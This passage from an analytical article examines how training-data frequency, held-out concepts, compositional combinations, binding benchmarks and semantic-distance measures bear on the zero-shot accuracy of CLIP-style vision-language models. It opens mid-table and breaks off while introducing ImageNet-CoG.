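| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 75.3% | 51.0% | 24.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 79.2% | 63.0% | 16.2 |
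| SO400M | WebLI | 83.4% | 67.3% | 16.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-DFN | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

The paper's text reports a gap of up to 20 points, but its full results include gaps of up to 37. The best models have much smaller gaps. High-capacity models scored about 1.58 points higher on Let It Wag! for each extra point on ImageNet. The highest score, 71.9%, is from a model released by 2024, so it is a poor guide to the best models at the end of 2026.

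The last two models in the table have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by almost 5 points on Let It Wag!, so the test provides information that ImageNet doesn't. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because many of its classes are easily confused bird species, snakes or aircraft models, which might be hard to tell apart even with plenty of training pictures.

Some of the "rare" concepts are also surprising, such as the Irish wolfhound, the Scottish terrier, the eel and the ladle. Several are classes in ImageNet. The count probably missed many pictures of Scottish terriers, since 400 million web images are unlikely to include so few. It is also unclear how the list was made. The researchers say they removed every concept with a count of zero, but the red-necked grebe has a count of zero in their statistics.

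### What a count of zero means

The main plots leave out zero-count concepts because the counting method misses many examples, but a separate analysis includes them. Udandarao and colleagues say that accuracy is significantly lower on these concepts than on the others. That is true for the three smaller training sets, but for LAION-400M, the ViT-B/16 model gets 51.8% on concepts with no counted pairs and 52.1% on those with 1 to 10. Two other models trained on LAION-400M do better on the zero-count concepts, by 1.0 and 1.6 points.

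This accuracy is more likely to reflect undercounting than impressive generalisation. Udandarao and colleagues set a high threshold for tagging images because they preferred missing some examples to including wrong ones, and their caption search doesn't look for synonyms. If the counts were accurate, the models would be naming more than half of the images, or nearly half for the smallest model, without having seen any captioned examples of the concept.

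If the search finds only 5% of the real examples, a concept with 20 captioned pictures has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being counted zero times. LAION-400M is over 100 times larger than CC-3M, so a concept with a count of zero there can have many more real examples.

A descriptive name can help a model recognise a concept. A model that has learned "red", "neck" and "grebe" separately has a good chance of picking out a red-necked grebe, even if the full name never appears in its training data. A zero count shows only that this search found nothing, so anyone who wants to claim that a concept is new should also search for synonyms, spelling variants and scientific names.

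### Is frequency the cause?

Udandarao and colleagues showed that concept frequency predicts average accuracy. This is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's subtitle, that frequency "determines" performance, because they compared different concepts within a trained model and didn't change the number of examples of a concept and retrain.

Rare concepts may be harder for reasons other than their rarity. The classification plots pool 17 tests, including CIFAR-10, where a model chooses among ten everyday categories, and CUB, where it chooses among 200 species of bird. Everyday categories are both common in web captions and easy to distinguish, so part of the trend could come from differences in difficulty between tests. Comparing only concepts from the same test would remove some of this problem. Comparing training sets helps less, because mostly the same concepts are rare in all of them.

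The tagger could also create a false correlation. If a bird species is hard for neural networks to recognise, RAM++ will miss many of its pictures, which lowers the count, and CLIP will misclassify it, which lowers the accuracy. The species would then look rare even if the training data had plenty of pictures of it. Tagging errors can't explain the whole trend, though, because it also appears when the count uses captions alone.

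Averaging makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single concepts. The plots group concepts into bins by frequency and show the average accuracy in each bin. In a hypothetical case, suppose differences in frequency spread accuracy by 6 points (one standard deviation) and everything else spreads it by 25. The correlation between log frequency and accuracy over single concepts would be

6 / √(6² + 25²) ≈ 0.23

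With 100 concepts in each bin, averaging would shrink the other influences from 25 points to 2.5, and the correlation would become

6 / √(6² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.92

A high correlation between bin averages is good evidence of a trend, but it doesn't mean the number of beagles in a model's training data can predict its accuracy on beagles. Accuracy varies especially widely among common concepts, which Udandarao and colleagues attribute to words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", and to broad categories such as "dog".

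The accuracy table gives a stronger reason to doubt the word "determines". With the same image encoder, accuracy on concepts with 1 to 10 counted pairs is 12% after training on CC-3M and 52% after training on LAION-400M, a difference of 40 points. Within LAION-400M, accuracy is less than 19 points higher for concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs than for those with 1 to 10. Examples that the count missed could explain some of the 40-point difference. Even so, the rest of the training data appears to matter at least as much as the examples of the concept itself, perhaps because a model that has seen many kinds of terrier needs fewer pictures to learn another.

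Other research on imbalanced data is consistent with concept frequency having a real but partial effect. Udandarao and colleagues cite concurrent work by Parashar and colleagues, who counted concepts in the captions of LAION-2B and also found that CLIP has trouble with rare ones. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ask why CLIP copes with imbalance better than classifiers trained on labels. These findings are compatible, because a model can lose less accuracy on rare concepts than an ordinary classifier does and still lose a lot.

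### Names that never appear in the captions

A cleaner test uses concepts whose names are missing from the training data. Chen, Huang and colleagues published one, LAION-Beyond, in *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training* (2025). It has 106,052 images of 674 concepts whose names are absent from LAION-400M's captions, and 51,330 images of 324 concepts whose names are present. The concepts cover nine domains: animals, insects and spiders, plants and fungi, food, attire, folk art, architecture, landmarks and Pokémon.

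To find absent names, the researchers asked GPT-4 for more concepts of the same kind as those in the captions, then checked each one against a list of LAION-400M's words and phrases. For living things, they took species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and checked both the common and scientific names. They chose the present concepts from LAION-400M's rarer names so that the comparison wouldn't simply be between obscure and famous things.

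The first test checked whether OpenCLIP's image encoder separates the concepts without using their names. The image embeddings were grouped into clusters, and the test measured how well the clusters matched the true classes. The second test was ordinary zero-shot classification.

| | Names absent from training | Names present in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, all domains | 63.13% | 68.15% |
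| Zero-shot accuracy, all domains | 18.67% | 53.38% |
| Clustering accuracy, food | 80.65% | 81.72% |
| Zero-shot accuracy, food | 8.88% | 56.93% |

The image encoder groups pictures of an unnamed dish almost as well as pictures of a named one, but the model usually can't match the group to its name. The image encoder seems to generalise much better than the link between images and words.

Another experiment supports this. A text encoder first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers learned in training. Chen and colleagues adjusted only the numbers for the new names, using four labelled images per class, and left the image encoder and the rest of the text encoder unchanged. Accuracy on the absent concepts rose from 18.67% to 77.74%. This is no longer zero-shot classification, but it shows that the image embeddings already held most of the information needed to tell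 the classes apart.

The comparison between absent and present names isn't quite fair, because each domain has about 75 absent concepts and only 36 present ones, which gives a model more wrong answers to choose from when the concept is absent. Chen and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying each accuracy by that group's share of the classes. This would change the averages in the table to 12.6% for absent names and 17.3% for present ones. But the adjustment only rescales the scores and doesn't estimate accuracy on lists of equal length. Drawing the same number of classes from each group would be better. Still, a longer list is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one for food.

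### Absent names, possibly familiar objects

Chen and colleagues judged by name whether objects were absent from LAION-400M, so its images may well include them. A photograph of a regional stew might have the caption "dinner at grandma's", and the caption for a photograph of a temple might name only the city. The good clustering therefore doesn't prove that the image encoder can handle kinds of object that were missing from its training images.

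Many of the names for food, attire, folk art, landmarks and buildings are in languages other than English, while most of LAION-400M's captions are in English. Some of the failures may therefore also come from a text encoder that handles those languages poorly. LAION-Beyond shows most clearly that OpenCLIP often can't match an unfamiliar name to a picture, even when the picture is easy to group with others of its kind.

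The results for larger training sets are puzzling. Chen and colleagues kept only the absent names that were also missing from LAION-2B and from LAION-5B, then tested models trained on those sets. For LAION-2B, accuracy on absent and present names was similar before the adjustment for the number of classes. For LAION-5B, accuracy was significantly higher on the absent names, with or without the adjustment.

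That is the reverse of the main finding, and the paper doesn't explain it. Screening against a larger vocabulary can only shorten the list of absent names, and a shorter list makes classification easier. The test concepts also change with the model, so the three results aren't directly comparable. Separate results for LAION-5B cover only four of the nine domains (animals, insects, plants and Pokémon). In those domains, accuracy on absent names was between 22% and 34% with LAION-5B, and between 15% and 20% with LAION-400M.

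Chen and colleagues conclude that more data offers no promise of fixing the problem for concepts that remain absent, but their own LAION-5B result is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. LAION-Beyond is good evidence about models trained on LAION-400M, but it will remain weak evidence about the effect of scale until someone tests the same concepts and class lists on models trained on each dataset.

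### Holding out concepts on purpose

An experiment from October 2026 avoids some of these uncertainties by removing familiar concepts from the paired data. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) started with an image encoder trained only on images and class labels, and a language model trained only on text. Each could already handle the held-out concepts. For example, the image encoder could classify zebras, and the language model could explain what a zebra is. The researchers then trained a connection between the two models on image-text pairs that included no zebras.

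The small experiments held out five concepts: zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. The large experiments added ten more, such as violin and volcano, and held out five at a time. Filtering removed every pair whose text contained a held-out concept's name, along with any image that a CLIP model scored as likely to show the object. This removed at most 9% of the data. The test used about 100 ImageNet pictures per concept.

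| Combined model | Held-out concepts removed | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that picks a matching text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small model that writes captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, which writes answers | 21.5% | 87.3% |

In one case, LLaVA described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". The image encoder had passed on information about the animal's stripes and general shape, and the language model could use the word "zebra", but the connection between the two components had not learned to link that information to the word.

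Because the researchers changed the data and retrained, the result shows that removing the paired examples caused the failure, whereas the log-linear trend is only a correlation. The result applies most directly to models built by joining two already trained parts. The main encoders here were frozen or only lightly adjusted, whereas CLIP trains its two encoders together, so the size of the effect may differ for CLIP.

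Gideoni and colleagues argue that the failure will persist at any scale, because images and text carry different information. The table supports this less strongly than they suggest, since the largest model did much better than the small ones. They consider leaked examples a possible reason for the difference. When they applied a stricter image filter, LLaVA's accuracy on the held-out concepts fell by about half. Longer answers have more chances to mention the right object, but they don't seem to explain the difference, because accuracy was still 19.6% when the model was limited to naming the main object.

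The experiment's filter at first accidentally left in about 20 image-text pairs because it searched for "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush". Those few examples were enough for the large model to detect toothbrushes much more often. This fits the idea that the first few examples of a concept help the most, and it shows that a small gap in a word search can spoil a test of unseen concepts.

### Teaching a concept from a description

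A written description might be enough to connect a new name to the right shapes and textures if the image encoder already responds to them. Barbano, Molinaro and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Knowledge Transfer Across Modalities with Natural Language Supervision* with three concepts they expected to be rare: the moongate (a circular opening in a garden wall), the tonometer (an instrument for measuring pressure in the eye) and the gyroscope.

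The method starts with a description that doesn't use the concept's name, such as "a perfectly circular archway built from uniformly cut stones". It then adjusts the pixels of an image, starting from random noise, until CLIP's embedding of the image is close to its embedding of the description. It makes ten such images for each concept and briefly trains the image encoder to match these, rather than real pictures of the concept, with captions that include the name.

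| Model and concept | Before | After | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, moongate | 0% | 60% | 58.1%, 56.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, tonometer | 50% | 80% | 58.1%, 55.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, tonometer | 31.6% | 79.0% | 70.8%, 70.6% |

All results in the table use the same training speed. Faster training raised the smaller model's accuracy on moongates to 100% but cut its ImageNet accuracy to 50.4%.

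These gains agree with the finding from LAION-Beyond that the problem is often the name, but the evidence is weak. Barbano and colleagues say they collected ten images per concept (although some of the larger model's percentages fit 19 images better), so each image changes the score by several percentage points. They also chose concepts that they thought CLIP might get wrong. Since OpenAI hasn't released its training data, we can't tell whether moongates were absent from it or only rare, and the larger CLIP model recognised 79% of them without any help.

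### Products newer than the training data

When a model's training data is closed, researchers can't search it for test concepts, but they can test the model on products announced after the data was collected, whose names can't be in the captions. Halbe, Tian and colleagues (2024) built such a test, Products-2023, in *Grounding Descriptions in Images informs Zero-Shot Visual Recognition*. It has 1,500 images in 27 categories. They used it to evaluate GRAIN, their variant of CLIP, which learns to match detailed descriptions to parts of an image as well as captions to whole images.

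| Model | Accuracy on Products-2023 |
|---|---|
| CLIP, trained by Halbe and colleagues | 33.65% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 42.08% |
| GRAIN | 45.24% |

Random guessing would give 3.7%, so all three models do far better than chance. The CLIP model in this comparison is much weaker than OpenAI's because Halbe and colleagues trained it on the Conceptual Captions sets, which have at most 12 million pairs.

Halbe and colleagues describe the products as launched after 2023, but the list includes Google Glass, Microsoft's HoloLens and the Toyota Tundra, which were all on sale years before. Some of the other products are new only in a narrow sense. An iPhone 15 looks much like earlier iPhones, and the name "Apple Watch Series 9" identifies the product as a watch. Recognising a watch or a pickup truck rules out most of the 27 options, so a model may need only familiar concepts to answer correctly.

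Unlike the plain CLIP model, GRAIN also received LLaVA's descriptions of its training images and, at test time, a language model's descriptions of each product. Its higher score could come from this added information as well as from better generalisation.

Tests based on dates also expire. The Apple Vision Pro was new to a model trained on data from 2021, but the web now has years of captioned photographs of it. An evaluator in late 2026 would need products that appeared after the model's cut-off date, and would have to check that no announcement or leaked picture came out before that date. The most informative products would be those that don't look like older products and whose names don't describe them, which rules out most phones, watches and cars.

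## Testing new combinations of familiar concepts

A model shows compositional generalisation if it recognises a sketch of a lion after training on other sketches and on photographs of lions, but on no sketched lions. Counts of single concepts aren't evidence of this, because they would be the same for a model that had only memorised the combinations in its training data.

No training set has every combination. The 4,029 concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted form about 8.1 million pairs and nearly 11 billion groups of three. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) searched LAION-400M for adjective-noun combinations and found no examples of most of them. Even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or missing. The researchers also trained image classifiers on simple artificial pictures, and found that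 accuracy on new combinations improved when the training set had a wider variety of combinations, but not when it only had more pictures of the same ones.

### How to hold out a combination

A test of new combinations works as follows:

1. Choose two parts, such as a class (lion) and a style (sketch), and confirm that the training data has examples of each without the other.
2. Search the training data for the two together. If there are any examples, choose another combination, or remove them and retrain the model.
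3. Test the model on images of the combination.
4. Test a second model that did train on the combination, since the images may be hard for other reasons.

*CREPE* (2023) has tests of this kind for three public training sets, including LAION-400M. It sorts combinations into three groups: those that appear in the training data, new combinations of familiar parts, and combinations with an unfamiliar part. However, searches of the training data miss examples, and pictures of unseen combinations are hard to produce, as *Investigating Compositional Generalization in CLIP Models* points out. Building the training set from labelled images avoids both problems.

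### Leaving out a style, or part of one

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on ImageNet-Captions, which is almost entirely photographs, combined with images from DomainNet. The test images showed 15 classes, including lions, pizzas and traffic lights, in one of DomainNet's five non-photographic styles. The models had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes.

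All the training sets had photographs of every class, and their sizes were similar. The four main ones differed in what else they included:

- nothing else, which gives a lower bound
- every style except the test style, for all classes
- only the test style, for the 330 classes that weren't in the test
- every other style for all classes, plus the test style for those 330 classes

For comparison, the researchers added the missing pictures to the most varied set, so that it had every class in every style.

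| Training data besides photographs | Clipart | Sketches | Paintings | Infographics | Quick drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.3% | 19.5% | 34.1% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| other styles | 27.4% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| test style, 330 classes | 17.1% | 19.2% | 31.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| other styles, and test style for 330 classes | 27.6% | 28.1% | 34.6% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| every style, every class | 36.6% | 44.3% | 41.8% | 18.8% | 51.5% |

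Training on other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap between the first row and the last for both clipart and sketches, but none of it for paintings. Clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and quick drawings hardly helped.

The rest of the gap closed slowly as the researchers added pictures of the test classes in the test style. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of pictures added, except for quick drawings, where the first examples helped most. Accuracy on sketches can exceed 44.3%. A model trained only on photographs and sketches, with all classes in both, reached 50.3%, probably because a training set of fixed size can hold more sketches when it includes fewer styles.

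### Why seeing some sketches can hurt

When sketches of 330 classes were added to the other styles in the training data, a model's accuracy on sketches of 15 other classes was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% without them, though one would expect the added sketches to help.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using a shortcut. Every sketch in the training data showed one of the 330 classes, so the model could learn that a sketch always belongs to one of them. The test still includes those classes as possible answers, so the model might call a sketched lion a tiger.

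To check this, the researchers replaced the sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch, using only classes that weren't possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on everything. The replacement sketches also came from a different source and showed different classes, which might have helped. But when the researchers kept the new sketches and varied how many of the 330 classes they added back, accuracy mostly fell as they added more.

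The same model design can therefore look weak or fairly strong at compositional generalisation, depending on whether the possible answers include the classes it has seen in the test style. In ordinary use, the possible answers will often include those classes.

The starting data also affects how much adding other styles helps. When the researchers replaced ImageNet-Captions with CC12M, a collection of 12 million web images, the model with no added styles already scored 48.3% on sketches, and adding the other styles raised this only to 51.2%. They attribute this to domain contamination, since CC12M already has many sketches and clipart images.

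Kempf and colleagues also suggest that compositional generalisation could explain why CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches after similarity pruning. It may have contributed, but the pruning didn't hold out any combination of class and style.

### Shared features and the failure on quick drawings

Quick drawings are very simple doodles. The model was trained on all the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes. It correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% from the 15 classes whose doodles were not in its training data.

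The researchers first suspected the captions, because half of them named the style and might have taught the model to separate doodles from other images. Using only captions that didn't mention style brought doodle embeddings closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

For each class in each style, they then estimated how much each neuron in the image encoder contributed to the score for the correct class and kept the top 10% in every layer. They linked each of these neurons to the three earlier ones that influenced it most. The result is a circuit, a map of the main steps by which the model recognises, say, a sketched lion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles was 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles.

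Their explanation is that a model can recognise a new combination if it processes both styles in much the same way. A sketched lion activates many of the features that the model learned from photographs and clipart of lions. Doodles seem to go through a more separate set of steps, which works only for the classes it was trained on. In line with this, models trained on more styles shared more of their most important features between styles, about 7 percentage points more for clipart and 4 for sketches.

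This is plausible, but the difference in circuit similarity is modest and only one style failed so badly. The researchers didn't directly change how much the circuits overlap, so the separate processing could be a symptom of the failure instead of its cause.

### Predicting retrieval from counts of single objects

Researchers can test new combinations of objects on a model trained on ordinary web data. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used two standard sets of captioned photographs, in which a model must find the right image for a caption or vice versa. They used the method of Udandarao and colleagues to count how often 945 kinds of object appeared in each model's training data. They treated an item as a new combination if each of its objects appeared in the training data but no single image-caption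 pair contained them all.

To predict success, they took the geometric mean of the counts for an item's n objects:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears in a million training pairs and another in 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is √(1,000,000 × 100), or 10,000. Adding 100 pairs with the rare object raises this mean as much as adding a million pairs with the common one.

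As this average rose, models became steadily more likely to rank the right answer in their top ten, for both new and known combinations. They did about equally well on both when searching for images, but slightly worse on new combinations when searching for captions. The pattern held across several architectures and training sets, including one made of artificial images.

The new combinations may differ only slightly from ones in the training data, though. A picture of a dog, a frisbee, a bench and an umbrella would count as a new combination even if the training data had thousands of pictures with any three of them. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look at partial combinations like these.

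A search of the training data can wrongly count a combination as new if it fails to detect some of the objects. Suppose a combination has four objects, and the search detects each one in 30% of the image-text pairs that contain it, independently of the others. It would detect all four in only 0.8% of the pairs that contain them all (0.3⁴). A combination with 100 real examples would then have a 44% chance of being missed every time and counted as new.

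A model can also do well at retrieval without representing how the objects relate. For example, it can look for images that contain a dog and a frisbee, whether or not the dog is holding the frisbee. The results are good evidence that CLIP recognises familiar objects in varied combinations, which is a limited form of compositional generalisation.

### Accuracy on words that rarely appear together

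Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, asked whether it matters how often two concepts appear together. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Suppose that out of a million captions, 1,000 mention a broom and 10,000 mention a floor. By chance, 10 would mention both. If 200 do, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(200/10), or about 3.0. If "piano" also appears in 10,000 captions but only 2 of them mention a broom, the PMI is log(2/10), or about −1.6. Because the formula divides by the frequency of each word, a low value doesn't just mean that the words are rare.

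In one study, researchers generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from an ImageNet class with something else, and tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. They compared its accuracy with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair, which measures how much more often two concepts occur together than chance would predict. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. A much larger CLIP model had nearly the same gap, 13.4 points.

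Image generators may draw odd combinations badly, so the researchers also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. On these edited photographs, the gap was 10 points and the correlation was 0.75. Fine-tuning on edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point but made little difference on the generated images, so the model had apparently learned to cope with pasted objects rather than with unusual combinations in general.

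The gap could have two causes. The model may be worse at recognising an object among things that rarely appear with it, or it may be using the surroundings to guess what the object is. For example, a stage suggests that a blurry object on it is a microphone. Either cause would make accuracy rise with PMI, and the experiments don't separate them.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Wiedemer and colleagues' measurements are compatible with Qu and Xie's, although their conclusions sound contradictory. Wiedemer and colleagues say CLIP gains an independent understanding of each kind of object, while Qu and Xie say its biases reflect co-occurrence rather than an understanding of individual concepts.

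The retrieval tests use ordinary photographs, where even new combinations usually consist of things that belong together, whereas Qu and Xie deliberately included unlikely pairs such as a muffin and a rifle. Retrieval also gives credit if the right answer is anywhere in the top ten, while classification requires the model to rank one class first even though the image also contains another object.

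Even on the least familiar pairs, the reported gap implies an accuracy of at least about a third, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. CLIP's ability to recognise an object does transfer to unusual settings, but with some loss of accuracy. Comparing the two influences directly would require predicting success on the same images from both the single-object counts and the PMI.

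### Which colour belongs to which object

In a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, a model may detect red, blue, a cube and a sphere without identifying which colour goes with which shape. Matching each colour to its shape is called binding. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) reports that CLIP did well on single phrases such as "red cube", but that every model tested was essentially at chance when the task required binding.

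In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026) found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings each contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but that the model treats a caption like an unordered list of words when matching it to an image.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, offer an explanation. Adding up one vector for each concept in a scene reproduces most of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, up to 71% for images and 84% for text. But such a sum is the same whichever way the colours go:

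(red + cube) + (blue + sphere) = (blue + cube) + (red + sphere)

Multiplying each object's colour by its shape before adding the results distinguishes a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. If red is 1, blue 2, cube 3 and sphere 5, simply adding the four values gives 11 for both scenes. With multiplication, the first scene gives 1×3 + 2×5 = 13 and the second gives 2×3 + 1×5 = 11.

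CLIP's embeddings contain more than the sum of the individual concepts, but the extra information doesn't seem to follow a rule that extends to new objects. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's image embeddings from a list of the concepts in each scene. For objects left out of this training, the predicted embeddings identified the right combinations less than 20% of the time.

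The researchers also trained CLIP-style models from scratch on artificial scenes, and these models learned to bind unseen combinations almost perfectly. With 400 possible objects, this required training on about half of them. When there were 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%. Using two separate encoders therefore doesn't make CLIP's failure inevitable, although nobody knows how much coverage real photographs would require.

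### Scoring well by recognising familiar pairings

Many tests of binding pair one image with two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. A model can often choose correctly without using the image, because a caption such as "a brown dog on green grass" is much more familiar than "a green dog on brown grass".

The test below and its two models are invented. The first model ignores the image and always picks the caption with familiar pairings, guessing if both captions are equally familiar. The second model uses the image and picks the correct caption 65% of the time on every kind of item.

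| Which caption has familiar pairings | Items | First model correct | Second model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the correct one | 50 | 50 | 32.5 |
| only the altered one | 10 | 0 | 6.5 |
| both | 35 | 17.5 | 22.75 |
| neither | 5 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| total | 100 | 70 | 65 |

The first model scores 5 points higher even though it does not use the image. On the 40 items where either both captions or neither caption is familiar, it scores 50%, while the second model still scores 65%.

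Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, found this imbalance in a real test. They compared the captions in ARO VG-A, a test of attributes, with the attribute-object pairings in COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs. The correct captions overlapped with COCO 79.8% of the time, and the altered ones 41.8%. For a model that only looks for familiar captions,

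accuracy = 50% + (share of correct captions that are familiar − share of altered captions that are familiar) / 2

If the two percentages are treated as these shares, the model would score 69% without seeing a single image.

Many methods for improving CLIP train on COCO. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) compares models on 16 tests of this general kind, several of which take their images from COCO or from Visual Genome, another collection of annotated photographs. The best four models had all been fine-tuned on COCO and averaged 56–58%, against 52% for ordinary CLIP.

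When Peng and colleagues kept only the items where all or none of the pairings overlapped with COCO, the ranking of the models changed. They also made an artificial test for which they knew which combinations were in the training data. Nine CLIP models were most accurate on pairings they had seen, less accurate on partly unseen ones, and least accurate on completely unseen ones. Two other real tests, BiVLC and VisMin, broadly showed the same drop, with more noise.

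The overlap with COCO doesn't prove that training on COCO caused the higher scores. Brown dogs are common in any collection of photographs, so a caption that overlaps with COCO is probably also familiar from the original pretraining data. *Flow-CLIP* (2026), a method for improving binding, still scored higher than a rival method on all four ARO tasks when both were trained on CC3M, a web collection, instead of COCO. The strictest check would use only test items that have no pairings in common with COCO, but this is hard to do on ARO VG-A because only 1.2% of its items qualify.

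Another safeguard is to use two images and two captions, with each caption correct for only one image. The model passes only if it picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. A model that scores at random passes one time in six, because the two correct pairs must have the two highest of the four similarity scores. A model that prefers the more familiar caption for both images always fails. *CompoSET* (2026) reports results for a standard CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on tests with both kinds of scoring.

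| Test | Chance | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe (one image, two captions) | 50.0% | 78.6% |
| BiVLC | 16.7% | 47.2% |
| ColorSwap | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| Winoground | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| CompoSET | 16.7% | 4.4% |

A larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14, reached 32.0% on ColorSwap but only 10.5% on Winoground and 8.4% on CompoSET.

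## Measuring semantic distance between test and training data

A model that has never trained on an otterhound may still recognise one if its training data included many beagles and foxhounds, but the data may contain nothing as similar to a tonometer. Both concepts would have a frequency of zero, so counting image-caption pairs can't distinguish the two cases. Semantic distance, which measures how far apart concepts or sets of concepts are in meaning, might distinguish them.

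To help judge a zero-shot score, a measure of semantic distance needs to show how far each test concept is from a named training set. For example, an otterhound is close to a collection of dog photographs and far from a collection of aircraft photographs. The measure also has to separate meaning from appearance, because a sketch and a photograph of a beagle look different but show the same concept, while a coiled rope can look like a snake. To be worth calculating, it also has to predict accuracy better than concept frequency alone.

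### Distance in a hierarchy

WordNet, the database that supplied ImageNet's class names, arranges concepts in a hierarchy, with "beagle" under "hound" and "hound" under "dog". The simplest distance is path length, the number of steps on the shortest route between two concepts. It counts every step equally, even though some steps cover a much larger difference in meaning than others.

Lin similarity deals with this by using the size of the smallest category that contains both concepts. Each concept c has an information content,

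IC(c) = −log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of all concepts in the hierarchy that fall under c, counting c itself. A narrow category such as "hound" has high information content, and the root of the hierarchy, which contains everything, has none. The similarity of concepts a and b is then

Lin(a, b) = 2 × IC(smallest shared category) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

This is 1 for identical concepts and 0 for concepts that share only the root.

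Suppose a hierarchy has 10,000 concepts, including 1,000 mammals, 1,000 containers and 10 hounds. Otterhounds and beagles are directly under "hound", tabbies are under "cat", and buckets and teapots are directly under "container". Using base-10 logarithms (the base cancels out), the information content is 4 for "otterhound", "beagle", "tabby", "bucket" and "teapot", 3 for "hound", and 1 for "mammal" and "container".

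| Pair | Smallest shared category | Path length | Lin similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| otterhound and beagle | hound | 2 | 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75 |
| bucket and teapot | container | 2 | 2 × 1 / 8 = 0.25 |
| otterhound and tabby | mammal | 5 | 2 × 1 / 8 = 0.25 |
| otterhound and teapot | root | 6 | 0 |

A bucket is as close to a teapot as an otterhound is to a beagle when distance is measured by path length. Lin similarity rates the two dogs as more alike, because sharing a category of 10 things is much more informative than sharing a category of 1,000.

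A test concept's distance from a whole training set is its distance from the closest training concept. If the training classes are beagle, tabby and teapot, the otterhound's highest similarity to any of them is 0.75 and the bucket's is 0.25, so their distances from the training set are 0.25 and 0.75.

Neither measure uses images or a neural network, so visual style can't affect the distances and the tested model can't influence them. But the hierarchy leaves out many useful relationships. A saddle is an artefact and a horse is an animal, so WordNet puts them far apart, even though they often appear in the same photograph. WordNet also lacks many of the things people test image-text models on, such as Pokémon and recent products.

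A bigger difficulty arises with web data. The captions in LAION-400M probably include most common nouns, so nearly every test concept would match itself and have a distance of zero. One way around this is to leave out the concept itself and consider only neighbours that are well represented:

distance(c) = 1 − the highest Lin(c, k) over all concepts k other than c that have at least m training pairs

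The concept's own frequency then remains separate from the distance, which shows whether the model had related concepts to learn from. The threshold m is arbitrary, so an evaluator should try several values.

### Accuracy at increasing distances from ImageNet

Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, used Lin similarity to build ImageNet-CoG, a set of five tests at increasing distances from ImageNet. They treated ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes as seen and drew unseen concepts from the full edition, which has 21,841. The procedure was:

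1. Remove the seen classes and every category above them. "Cat" goes, for example, because "tiger cat" is a seen class.
2. Remove everything under "person", any concept with fewer than 782 images, and 70 others that might be offensive or are too ambiguous.
3. Remove any concept that has another remaining concept below it. This leaves 5,146.
4. Rank these by their highest Lin similarity to any seen class.
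5. Divide the ranking into five levels of 1,000 concepts, with small gaps between them.

All the images come from the same collection, so their style and the labelling process stay roughly constant while the concepts change.

The researchers froze each model's image encoder, trained a linear classifier on its features using labelled images from a level, and tested the classifier on other images from that level, so the test isn't zero-shot. The table shows results for an ordinary ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and for a CLIP image encoder of similar size. The classifiers were trained on either all the available training images (about 730 to 1,300 per concept) or only one per concept.

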